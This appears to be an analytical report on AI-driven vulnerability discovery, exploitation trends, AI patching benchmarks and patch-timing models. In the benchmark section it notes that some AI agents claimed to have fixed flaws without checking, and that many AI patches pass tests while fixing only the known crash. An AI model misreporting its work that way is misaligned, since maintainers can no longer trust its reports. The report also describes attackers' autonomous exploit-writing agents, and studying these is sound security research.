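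Google's figures, from *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), come closest to showing that attackers use a stable share of disclosed flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that attackers had used 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The share for 2025 was similar, at about 0.26 percent of Epoch AI's total. The number of flaws that Google rates as high-risk grew much faster, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, which is four times the monthly rate. Google warns that such counts change as researchers discover past attacks, so the 2026 share may still rise to the 2025 level.

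Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, also found that disclosures grew faster than exploitation. In the second quarter, disclosures of high-severity and critical flaws doubled from a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40 percent.

The lists differ so much in size because their makers look in different places. VulnCheck collects reports from many organisations, and 79 of them were the first to report an attack on at least one of the 495 flaws. A third of the 495 were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. VulnCheck also runs decoy machines with real flaws to see what attackers try. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers tried 61 of the newly exploited flaws on these decoys. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list, so an organisation that patched only what CISA listed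 would have left the other 49 unfixed.

### Whether attackers prefer AI-found flaws

By July, attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 percent. Garrity treated this as roughly the same as the overall rate of 1.4 percent, but that rate divides attacks in the first half of 2026 by CVEs from the same period rather than following a fixed group of flaws. A closer match is the share of CVEs from the first half of 2026 that attackers used within 31 days, about 200 out of 35,000, or 0.6 percent. By that comparison, attackers may have used AI-found flaws about twice as often, though some of those flaws had been public for longer than a month. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent.

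The flaws credited to Anthropic look less attractive to attackers. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on 2 out of 442.

Google's researchers found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. They attribute the difference mostly to research programmes using the models to examine sensitive parts of important software. Attackers also favour those parts. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, which companies use to control machines from a distance. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

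### How soon attacks begin

The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Garrity concluded that flaws were reaching VulnCheck's list much faster. VulnCheck's breakdown of the delays points to a narrower change:

| First evidence of attack | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
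| 1–31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share attacked within 31 days rose only from 38 to 39 percent. The median fell mainly because attacks on flaws more than a year old made up less of the total. That would happen even if attackers had not sped up, because there are now so many recent flaws to attack.

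The second row shows a real acceleration. In six months, attackers began exploiting 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, almost as many as in all of 2025. This row would usually include attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch or announcement. Google's numbers show the same shift. Attacks that began before a patch existed, known as zero-days, rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Attacks on flaws that already had a patch, calculated by subtracting zero-days from Google's totals, rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6.

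Some attacks begin much sooner. Attackers were using a WordPress flaw ninety minutes after its patch came out in July, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The attacker that Dream's Hido Cohen described took nine hours to build a working exploit. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) found many attackers using React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, within days of its disclosure. People report these cases because the attackers were fast, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of the usual delay.

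Rapid7's third-quarter figures sound almost as alarming. Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*) and that high-severity flaws were exploited in an average of three days (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). VulnCheck's figure of 39 percent within a month must describe a different set of flaws. One likely reason is that VulnCheck includes flaws of any age, while a count limited to flaws disclosed during the quarter would contain no delay longer than three months.

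VulnCheck's table is a better guide to patching deadlines for the bank in the earlier example than the fastest cases are. Of the flaws that attackers took up in early 2026, 61 percent had no known attack until more than 31 days after publication. A bank that installed every patch within a month would have fixed those before the first known attack. A three-day rule is meant for the 15 percent in the table's second row, though it is still too slow for the WordPress flaw. No patching schedule would have been fast enough for most of the 23 percent attacked by the day of publication, and the bank would have needed filters or a way to limit the damage.

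### Attackers who use AI to study patches

Google's September study suggested that AI was helping attackers turn patches and announcements into exploits, but Google had no specific case until November. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that one such system studied security patches and produced exploits from them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system acted without human input when it attacked flaws that already had patches.

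Attackers have also been short of skilled people. If an expert needs two weeks to build an exploit, a criminal group will build a few each year and ignore thousands of other flaws. A system that builds exploits unaided removes that limit, so the small share of flaws that attackers use might rise. The existence of one such system does not show that this has happened. Rapid7 found AI use in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, although an attacker who wrote an exploit with a model's help may leave no sign of it.

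Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready also protects users less than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. So once word of the PHP flaws was out, the wait for October's patch was riskier than it would have been a few years ago.

### Why most new flaws may be able to wait

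Attackers gain little from additional flaws, because they need only one way in and already have plenty of old flaws to use. According to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*, nearly a third of the flaws that attackers used most in 2025 had been public for more than ten years.

New flaws also differ greatly in their usefulness to attackers. By the end of June, a policy of rushing out fixes for every flaw with a severity score of 9 or more would have covered about 3,700 CVEs. Talos checked these against EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. For 95 percent of them, the estimate was below 5 percent. Only 32 had a chance of 50 percent or more, and 25 of those were already on CISA's list. But small chances can add up. If the roughly 3,500 flaws with estimates below 5 percent had an average chance of 1 percent,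 attackers would be expected to use about 35 of them.

Microsoft's record updates tell a similar story. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that attackers were already using three of the 975 flaws in September's release and one of the 1,415 in October's. These counts cover attacks known at the time of release, so they leave out anyone who studied the patches afterwards. Talos expects the surge in disclosures to level off once AI has worked through old code, and the title of its post, *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), makes the same point. (Cisco sells tools for shielding unpatched machines.)

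### Why the low counts may mislead

The attacks may not have happened yet, or may have gone unnoticed. Attackers used a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, for 64 days before anyone knew, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). When exploit details became public, the number of cPanel machines taking part in malicious activity rose from 146 to 15,448 in one day. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) documents the break-ins in the PHP case, which came to light because researchers found the attacker's records.

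Delay explains less about the first half of 2026 than it seems to. Counting only attacks within 31 days of publication gives each group of flaws the same amount of time. By that measure, attackers used about 200 of the flaws published in those six months, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If later attacks follow the usual pattern, the final total for these flaws will also be close to earlier totals. But the number of CVEs grew much faster after June, and the flaws published in November have been public for a month at most.

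Successful patching could also keep the counts low, since an exploit is worth little to an attacker if everyone has installed the patch. This is plausible for browsers, which mostly update themselves. It is hard to believe for company servers, because Qualys found about two-thirds of known-exploited cases still open after a week. Rosendahl found that a third of the flaws CISA added by September dated from 2025 or earlier, which suggests that attackers still find plenty of unpatched machines. (That share was 46 percent in June, but it tends to fall through any year as new flaws accumulate.)

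The evidence up to September supports delaying fixes for most new flaws, provided someone checks early which ones are dangerous. The evidence is much weaker for flaws published since then.

### What would settle the question

VulnCheck could repeat its 31-day count for flaws published from July to November, then count again at 90 days and at a year. If attackers are ignoring most new flaws, all three counts should stay close to those for 2025. If attackers are taking longer to use them, only the 90-day and one-year counts should be well above those for 2025.

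To test whether patching is keeping down the number of flaws attackers use, researchers could compare equally serious flaws in programs that update themselves and programs that don't. If patching is working, there should be many more attacks on the programs that don't. Java programs would be a good place to look because they carry private copies of code that are slow to be patched.

Security firms could also search old traffic records for attacks that nobody recognised at the time, as they might have done for cPanel. If they found that attackers had used many of the 2026 flaws thought to be unused, the lists would be missing attacks.

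A count of attacked flaws would still leave out the number of victims. An attacker can use one exploit to break into ten thousand companies, and CISA's list will include that flaw only once. Insurers and incident-response firms know how many of their clients' break-ins began with a known flaw and how long a patch had been available. If those break-ins doubled while the list grew by a third, slow patching would be doing more harm than the list alone would indicate.

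## Tests of AI at finding and fixing flaws

If AI models are better at finding flaws than at fixing them, backlogs will grow even where maintainers use AI for both. Real projects are a poor place to compare the two skills, because a flaw can stay open for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a maintainer being on holiday. Researchers have therefore tested models on past flaws whose causes are known. The models work as agents, meaning they can run commands, edit code and try again until they reach a limit on time or money.

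AI looks better at fixing flaws when a patch only has to stop the known crash. A third or more of the patches that do so fail stricter checks.

### The same flaws for both tasks

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) made the fairest comparison of finding and fixing, using the same 920 flaws for both tasks. All were memory errors in open-source programs, and the typical program had about 613,000 lines of code. For the finding task, an agent received only the code and had to produce an input that crashed the program, then write a patch. For the fixing task, it also received a crashing input and a crash report. A patch succeeded if it stopped the crash and the project's own tests still passed. Agents had 90 minutes and $10 for each task.

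| Model | Found a flaw | Found a flaw and fixed it | Fixed a flaw it was given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 85.8% |

Every model was better at fixing flaws than at finding them, and GPT-5.4 fixed 97 percent of the flaws it found on its own. Shi and colleagues conclude that finding flaws is the main bottleneck, although the backlog would suggest the opposite.

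The tasks differed in difficulty, however. A crash report shows where the program failed, which gives an agent a place to start. The finding task was easier in another way, because any flaw counted. In about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes, the agent found a flaw other than the one the testers had in mind. Finding any flaw is good enough for an attacker, but a defender has to find the ones that attackers will find.

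AI is also improving faster at finding flaws than at fixing them. The three companies' newer models beat their predecessors by 15 to 38 percentage points at finding and by 2 to 29 at fixing, although the older models were tested on only 615 of the flaws. Without the cost limit, Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in 66 percent of cases instead of 40, but its fixing score rose by less than two points.

### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

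PHP's `range()` command lists the numbers between two endpoints. A flaw once made PHP crash when the endpoints were a number and an empty list, because PHP mistook the list for text. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two ways to fix it. PHP's developers corrected the faulty rule for recognising text. A more defensive patch would leave that rule alone and reject the endpoints unless both are text.

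Both patches stop the crash and pass all the tests PHP had at the time. But PHP is meant to accept a number together with a number written as text, such as 9.9 and "0". The defensive patch rejects that combination, so any program that relies on it would stop working. The bank's scanners in the earlier example failed for the same reason.

PHP's developers added a test for the mixed pair along with their fix, and the defensive patch fails it. Le and colleagues collected tests like this for 112 past bugs in 84 projects and hid them from the agents. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2 percent of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7 percent. The projects' older tests caught few of the bad patches, since 94.6 percent of Claude's patches passed them.

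AI-written patches are getting better. Of the patches that stopped the crash, 44 percent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.0 failed the hidden tests, compared with 33 percent of those by Opus 4.7. Some of these failures may be harmless, because developers' tests can check for a project's own conventions as well as essential behaviour.

Small details of a test can change the scores. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, it stopped 92 percent of the crashes in C and C++ programs, up from 72 percent, but its score on the hidden tests rose only from 28 to 36 percent. In a separate trial, an agent with web access looked up the developers' published fix.

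### When the cause is far from the crash

Many bad patches change the code where a program crashed instead of the code that caused the crash. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built *PatchBench* to test for this mistake, using 213 flaws whose causes lay outside the chain of functions listed in the crash report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that an agent could not reproduce the published fix from memory. This was a real risk, since about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark closely matched the developers' own.

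A patch had to stop the known crash and dozens of related ones. It also had to pass the project's tests and, on ordinary inputs, give the same results as a reference fix that the researchers had checked by hand. Each agent could spend $5 per task, and testing all 11 agents cost about $6,500.

| Test | Agent or model | Stopped the known crash | Passed the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 213 flaws | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol (best) | 97.2% | 59.2% |
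| Shen and colleagues, 213 flaws | Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |
| Le and colleagues, 112 bugs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Le and colleagues, 112 bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |

All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. The best agent scored 61.5 percent with a budget of $15 per task and did no better with $25. A sponsor who spends more can therefore get many more findings but few extra correct patches.

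The most common failure was a check added just before the crash, which blocked the known way to trigger the flaw but left others open. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, one such patch stopped one command from crashing but not similar ones. Worse, some programs could now continue with the wrong data without any sign of a problem. Another agent stopped a crash in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the feature that read details of encrypted connections.

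PatchBench probably understates how well AI fixes ordinary flaws. The developers' fix lay outside the crash report's chain of functions for only 92 of the older benchmark's 300 flaws, so Shen and colleagues were testing roughly the hardest third. But when they reviewed the best agent's successful patches by hand, they found that 7.1 percent left part of the cause unfixed.

### Why a flaw is easier to prove than a fix

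GPT-5.4 found flaws in 68 percent of cases, and the best agent in PatchBench wrote correct patches in 59 percent. These rates don't show whether AI is better at finding flaws or fixing them, because the tests used different flaws and standards.

The tests show that a flaw is easier to confirm than a fix. A crash proves within seconds that something is wrong with a program, but no automatic check proves that a patch is right, because the patch can fail on an input nobody thought to try. Shen and colleagues could compare each patch with a reference fix, which a maintainer facing a new flaw does not have.

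If a maintainer receives 100 patches from the best agent in PatchBench, for flaws as hard as those in the test, about 97 will stop the known crash, but 38 of those will be wrong. Nothing marks the wrong ones, so the maintainer has to review all 97. The agent's own account of its work may not help, since Shi and colleagues found that some agents claimed to have fixed a flaw without checking.

AI models write patches quickly, and the patches usually stop the crash, but people still have to work out which ones are right. By comparison, outside firms confirmed more than 90 percent of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, so maintainers can trust a checked report of a flaw more than the patch that comes with it.

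### DARPA's contest

The best-known test of AI at both finding and fixing flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help for about 143 hours. Organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source programs. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, because a patch saves developers more work (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*).

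Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that ran the contest with DARPA. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

Accounts of the final differ on the percentage of planted flaws that teams found and patched. DARPA reports that teams identified 86 percent of the flaws and patched 68 percent of those they identified. But teams patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, which is 80 percent, so the 68 percent must be a share of all 63 planted flaws. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77 and 61 percent because it counts 70 planted flaws. It also reports that patching a flaw took 45 minutes on average and that the total cost was $359,000, or about $152 for each successful result.

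In the final, the teams patched slightly fewer of the planted flaws than they found. The gap was wider for flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of these, of which the teams patched 12. The teams kept searching after the contest and had found 83 flaws in real software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The contest also produced early evidence that automatic checks let bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general patching agents, and experts reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

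The two highest-scoring teams got 16 and 21 percent of their submitted patches wrong. They used extra safeguards, such as trying several crashing inputs or having a model criticise the patch. Another team submitted no wrong patches, probably in part because it ran five more minutes of random tests on each patch and discarded those that failed. Two teams with looser filtering had more than two-thirds of their patches rejected, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. Extra checks therefore seem to reduce bad patches considerably, though a strict filter can also discard good ones.

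Reliability affected the scores more than skill did. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to systems that broke down, possibly because one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. The winning team's system kept working throughout.

### Patches that reach real projects

Maintainers care less about test scores than about whether patches work in real projects, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed thousands of reports on AI security tools and found that fixing flaws is the least measured part of the work. They date the first expert-level finding of flaws without human help to August 2025 and the first expert-level patching to September 2026. They suspect that the 13-month gap is partly because people rarely count correct patches.

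The best result found comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service that finds and fixes flaws for partner organisations. Only 0.53 percent of its fixes had to be rolled back, meaning removed after they were applied. This figure is not directly comparable with tests in which 40 percent of patches are wrong, because the service discards patches that fail its own checks before they reach the partner, and a rollback happens only if somebody notices a problem. A patch that fixes only part of a flaw, or breaks a feature few people use, can stay in place for years. The low rollback rate is therefore good evidence that the service rarely causes obvious failures, but weaker evidence that its patches remove the cause of the flaws.

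Maintainers' decisions are a more independent measure. Maintainers accepted 69 percent of the patches from Patch the Planet, the programme through which Calif examined PHP. That is close to the share of crash-stopping patches that pass the stricter tests, though maintainers can reject a sound patch because they dislike its style or have already written their own.

Better patches might not shrink the backlog much. Long before the current models, an automated tester called syzbot was sending bugs in bulk to the Linux kernel's developers, who fixed 26 percent of them within 90 days from 2019 to 2023. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 24 percent of the flaws reported through Patch the Planet and 25 percent of those that Anthropic sent after an outside review. Projects that had built Google's automated testing service into their own routine fixed 71 percent of the bugs it found within 90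 days. The comparison is rough because the programmes differ in the age and severity of their bugs, but it suggests that large batches of reports from outsiders pile up regardless of who or what finds the flaws.

### A reporter and a rumour

Two informal trials show that searching for flaws can now require little skill or information. Otto (2026), who had no coding experience, describes his search in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*. He asked a free AI model what kind of software to examine, and it suggested add-ons for WordPress. After six hours' work with two free models, he found a flaw in WPIDE, a file manager and code editor that runs on more than 40,000 sites. An attacker could have used it to make an administrator's browser carry out unwanted changes. Patchstack confirmed the flaw a day later, and it received a CVE number.

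This is one success, by a reporter who covers the security industry, and nobody knows how many other beginners tried and found nothing. But the reporter needed only six hours to find a flaw that other people then had to confirm, record and arrange to fix.

Freely downloadable models are only four to seven months behind the leading ones in cybersecurity, according to estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI cited by Lbath and colleagues. In a test by Anthropic, one such model, GLM 5.3, built working exploits for browser flaws in 12 percent of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which is four months older, succeeded in 14 percent.

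In the other trial, the developer quoted by Schneier knew roughly what an unpatched flaw was about, and his agents found it. According to a reader's comment on the post, he is a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, and he lacked access to the models in Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison responded that such fast discovery looks incompatible with open-source projects' habit of keeping flaws secret until a patch is ready.

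A single anecdote can't show how often a rumour is enough to find a flaw, but DARPA's contest provides some evidence that hints help. The teams' systems found 22 planted flaws that ordinary automated testing had missed. For 15 of these, the organisers had told the system which recent change to examine, although fewer than half of all the planted flaws came with that hint. A rumour similarly narrows an agent's search to one part of a large program.

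### The step that no test covers

None of these tests includes deployment, the stage at which hurried patches are supposed to have caused November's outages. Lbath and colleagues did not rate it because nobody has a comparable way to check the result.

The evaluations also favour software that is easy to build and test. Le and colleagues used only projects they could build and test in under half an hour. Shen and colleagues required a working set of tests, and Shi and colleagues dropped projects whose tests did not cover enough of the affected code. Each agent worked on one program in a sealed environment, where no other systems depended on that program.

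The bank in the earlier example may have no written record of how its systems depend on one another, and an agent that patched the document library would have no access to the old scanners. The agent's patch could pass every check described here, including the hidden tests, and still stop loan applications.

A laboratory could test deployment by building two copies of a network like the bank's, with old databases, unsaved settings and realistic traffic. Staff would install the same month of patches on both, using an AI model's help on only one, and researchers would count the failures and the hours of repair on each. A cheaper test could use a large company's records. Researchers would give a model last year's patches and a description of the company's systems, ask it which patches would cause trouble, and compare its answers with the failures that followed.

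## Models of backlogs and of when to patch

Nobody has run an experiment on hurried deployment, so this section relies partly on arithmetic. Simple models can show how long a backlog should outlast a surge of reports and how many failures to expect when the number of patches rises. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented unless a source is given.

### Ten weeks of reports, fifty weeks of catching up

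Suppose a security team can fix 100 flaws a week and normally receives reports of 80. Reports then jump to 200 a week for ten weeks. The team falls behind by 100 flaws each week, so the backlog reaches 1,000. When reports drop back to 80, the team can cut the backlog by only 20 flaws a week, so clearing it takes another 50 weeks.

Recovery is slow because it depends on spare capacity, which is small in any team whose size matches its usual work. A small increase in capacity therefore makes a large difference. If the team could fix 120 flaws a week throughout, the backlog would peak at 800 and clear in 20 weeks.

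The order in which a team fixes flaws matters as much as its speed. Suppose that 5 percent of the flaws are dangerous, and that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting in through each dangerous flaw every week it goes unfixed. If the team fixes flaws in order of arrival, one reported at the end of the surge waits ten weeks. The backlog averages 500 flaws over 60 weeks, so the flaws wait a combined 30,000 weeks. Dangerous flaws account for 1,500 of those weeks, so the team can expect about 15 attacks.

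If the team fixes dangerous flaws first, it can deal with each one in the week it arrives, because there are never more than ten. The expected number of attacks falls almost to zero. The backlog still reaches 1,000 and takes 50 weeks to clear, so a manager who watches only the size of the backlog will see no improvement.

This works only if staff can tell which flaws are dangerous and keep the list short. Claude rated 91.5 percent of one group of Anthropic's findings high or critical. If the team treated that share of its reports as urgent, it would have 183 urgent flaws a week during the surge and time for 100. Overwork also makes ranking worse. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the quality of triage under overload as

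Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

Here L is the number of incoming flaws divided by the number that staff can assess, and γ is how badly overload affects their judgement. If γ = 1 and twice as many flaws arrive as staff can assess, the quality of their judgement falls by half. The true value of γ is unknown, but even modest errors are harmful. If staff misjudged one in five of the dangerous flaws and left them in the ordinary queue, about three of the 15 attacks would happen after all.

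Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems, in which an attacker who takes over one machine can move on to others. With AI finding flaws eight times faster than before, doubling the capacity to fix them gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. Faster fixing thus helped more than separating systems in this network, where a few hubs connect everything, although the paper's abstract states that separation can help more in such networks.

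Real records support fixing the most serious problems first. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, replayed records from the Apache and Mozilla open-source projects, changing the order of the work but not the amount. Taking severe items first would have cut the wait for critical ones by 227 days at Apache and 59 at Mozilla. Apache probably gained more because its original order was further from one based on priority. Its priority labels predicted which items people fixed quickly barely better than chance. However, the records cover bugs in general, and no project has tried the new order in practice.

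Stucke also estimated, for five organisations, how much more of their critical work teams could keep up with if they borrowed up to a quarter of the capacity of others who knew the code. The gain ranged from nothing to 85 percentage points, so moving staff to where the work is may not help. A figure like "100 fixes a week" doesn't show this, because the people with spare time may never have seen the program that needs fixing.

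There is little sign so far that fixes are taking longer, as they should be if software makers' queues were filling up as in the example. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme that gives makers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had the highest median, 148 days, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixes. The medians leave out flaws that makers have yet to fix, and a maker can meet this programme's deadline by putting off other reports.

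### Choosing the day to install a patch

The queue model treats every fix as a gain, but a patch can break things. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, asked how long an administrator should wait before installing one. The risk from a faulty patch falls with time, as other users install it and report problems. The risk of attack grows, as attackers learn about the flaw and share tools for using it. Leaving aside the cost of the installation itself, their rule is to patch on the first day t when

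p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty, and p_breach is the chance that an attacker has broken in by then. C is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch.

To estimate p_fail, the researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had a patch. Vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of those patches, or 18 percent. Half of the faults were found within 17.5 days, though one took 500. The curve of resolved problems bent at about 10 and 30 days, so Beattie and colleagues suggested patching at one of those two points. They had only 20 faulty patches to work from, and because they had no usable general figures for p_breach, the suggested waits reflect when people discover bad patches but not how fast attackers move.

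Suppose that a new patch has a 4 percent chance of being faulty and that this chance halves every ten days. A break-in costs a bank five times as much as a bad patch, and its probability grows by 0.01 percentage points a day. On day 20, the chance of a faulty patch and five times the chance of a break-in both equal 1 percent, so the rule is to patch that day. If attackers become four times as fast, the two figures are equal on day 10, at 2 percent.

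Beattie and colleagues write that total risk is lowest where the two lines cross, but in general it isn't. Another day's wait is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from the patch by more than it adds to the risk of attack. With the same numbers, that gives a longer wait when attackers are slow and a shorter one when they are fast:

| | Slower attackers | Attackers four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
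| Day when the two risks cross | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of a faulty patch on that day | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Day with the lowest total risk | 25 | 5 |
| Chance of a faulty patch on that day | 0.7% | 2.8% |

By either method, faster attacks mean earlier patching and more failures. If a bank installed 1,000 such patches, each on the day with the lowest total risk, faster attacks would raise its failures from about seven to 28, and it would still be making the right choice. More failures therefore don't prove that the bank was careless, because it may have accepted them to avoid greater losses from break-ins.

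Waiting is useful because somebody else installs the patch first, so the model works less well if everybody follows it. If every bank waits until day 25, no bank learns anything before then. Even when others patch first, only the invented bank's own testing can show that a patch will stop its old scanners from working.

Beattie and colleagues left out the option of switching a service off, reasoning that anyone who can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. During October's PHP emergency, hundreds of site owners switched their websites off, including councils and government agencies that needed them.

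How much attacks have sped up depends on the measure. The average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant that Lbath and colleagues cite. Most of that change came before AI models were finding flaws in real software. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. Both figures cover only flaws that attackers used, for which a ten-day wait was already too long several years ago. Attackers ignore the great majority of flaws, and for these p_breach stays close to zero and the bank can test for weeks. Because no single waiting period suits both groups, there is a good case for sorting flaws as CISA's directive does.

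### How often security patches fail

The 18 percent in the 2002 study includes every patch that its maker replaced, even if the fault affected few users. Shostack, a co-author, wrote on a mailing list that administrators remember bad patches and forget good ones. He added that the study hadn't compared how serious the failures were.

A 2017 study of more than 4,000 security fixes in open-source projects estimated that about 7 percent failed to remove the flaw completely and about 5 percent introduced new errors, with some doing both. These estimates rest on a hand check of 50 cases, so the true rates could be quite different. Developers typically took a month to repair a fix that had broken something and half a year to complete one that had left part of the flaw. Waiting 30 days to install each patch would therefore have avoided only about half of the patches that broke something.

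The automatic tools that many projects use to update their libraries had a lower failure rate. In a 2021 study, 3 percent of the security updates they proposed "broke the build", meaning the program could no longer be assembled from its code. Developers notice this immediately, well before customers do.

Each of these studies measured faults in patches. The rate that matters for November is the share of installed patches that cause a serious outage. It must be far lower than the fault rate, since most faults are minor and most affect only some users.

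### What 1,400 changes do to the odds

Even a very low failure rate adds up. If each change has a chance p of causing a serious failure, and the changes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 16 percent for 170 changes, which is about the number of fixes in Microsoft's October 2025 update. It rises to about 75 percent for 1,400 changes, about the number a year later.

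This increase can happen without haste, because each change is as safe as before. If hurried staff skip some tests and p doubles to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,400 changes rises to 94 percent. An organisation that patches more will probably have more failures, even if it patches carefully. To show that haste is to blame, investigators would need evidence that the failure rate per change had risen.

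The 75 percent is also unrealistically high. If 1,000 large organisations had each made 1,400 changes at this failure rate in October, about 750 would have had a serious failure. Large public outages were rarer than usual that month. Some failures are never made public, but it is unlikely that so many were hidden, so either p is much lower than 0.1 percent or organisations make far fewer separate changes than the formula assumes.

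Microsoft's monthly package needs only one restart, so an office computer runs the risk of a bad restart once rather than 1,400 times. Many of the fixes are also for products that the organisation doesn't use. If only 300 apply to the bank, the chance of a failure falls to 26 percent. Bundling was already common in 2001, when Beattie and colleagues found one patch that covered seven CVE entries. But if one bad fix in a package of 300 breaks something, the bank may have to remove the whole package, which brings back all 300 flaws.

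Shared causes also break the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose that changes at the bank never fail in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth month the experienced engineers are away and each change has a 1 percent chance of failing. The average failure rate is still 0.1 percent. With 1,400 changes a month, the chance of at least one failure in a randomly chosen month falls from 75 percent to 10 percent, but the bad month brings about 14 failures. A manager who plans for the average of one or two failures a month will have too many staff on call in most months and far too few in the bad one.

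Outages at different organisations can also share a cause. Beattie and colleagues describe a flaw that affected about a dozen makers, and point out that makers of related systems often share fixes. A fault in a shared patch can cause trouble for all of their customers in the same week. Patching could produce a cluster of outages in this way, but the failures would then have a patch in common, and no one has named such a patch for November.

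### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

How long organisations will have to work at this pace depends on how many flaws are left. Cliff Steinhauer told Forlini that he hoped for a peak and then a decline, and Linus Torvalds has wondered whether Linux is already past its peak. A decline makes sense if each discovery leaves noticeably fewer flaws to find, but researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether it does.

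In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla reasoned that if searching uses up the supply of flaws, people should find fewer and fewer of them in any one release of a program. He found no reliable decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear downward trend. Even under assumptions that favoured a decline, people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

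Rescorla concluded that if the supply of flaws is practically endless, attackers would probably never have found the particular one a researcher reports. Announcing it then gives them a new way into every machine whose owner is slow to patch, while making the software hardly any safer.

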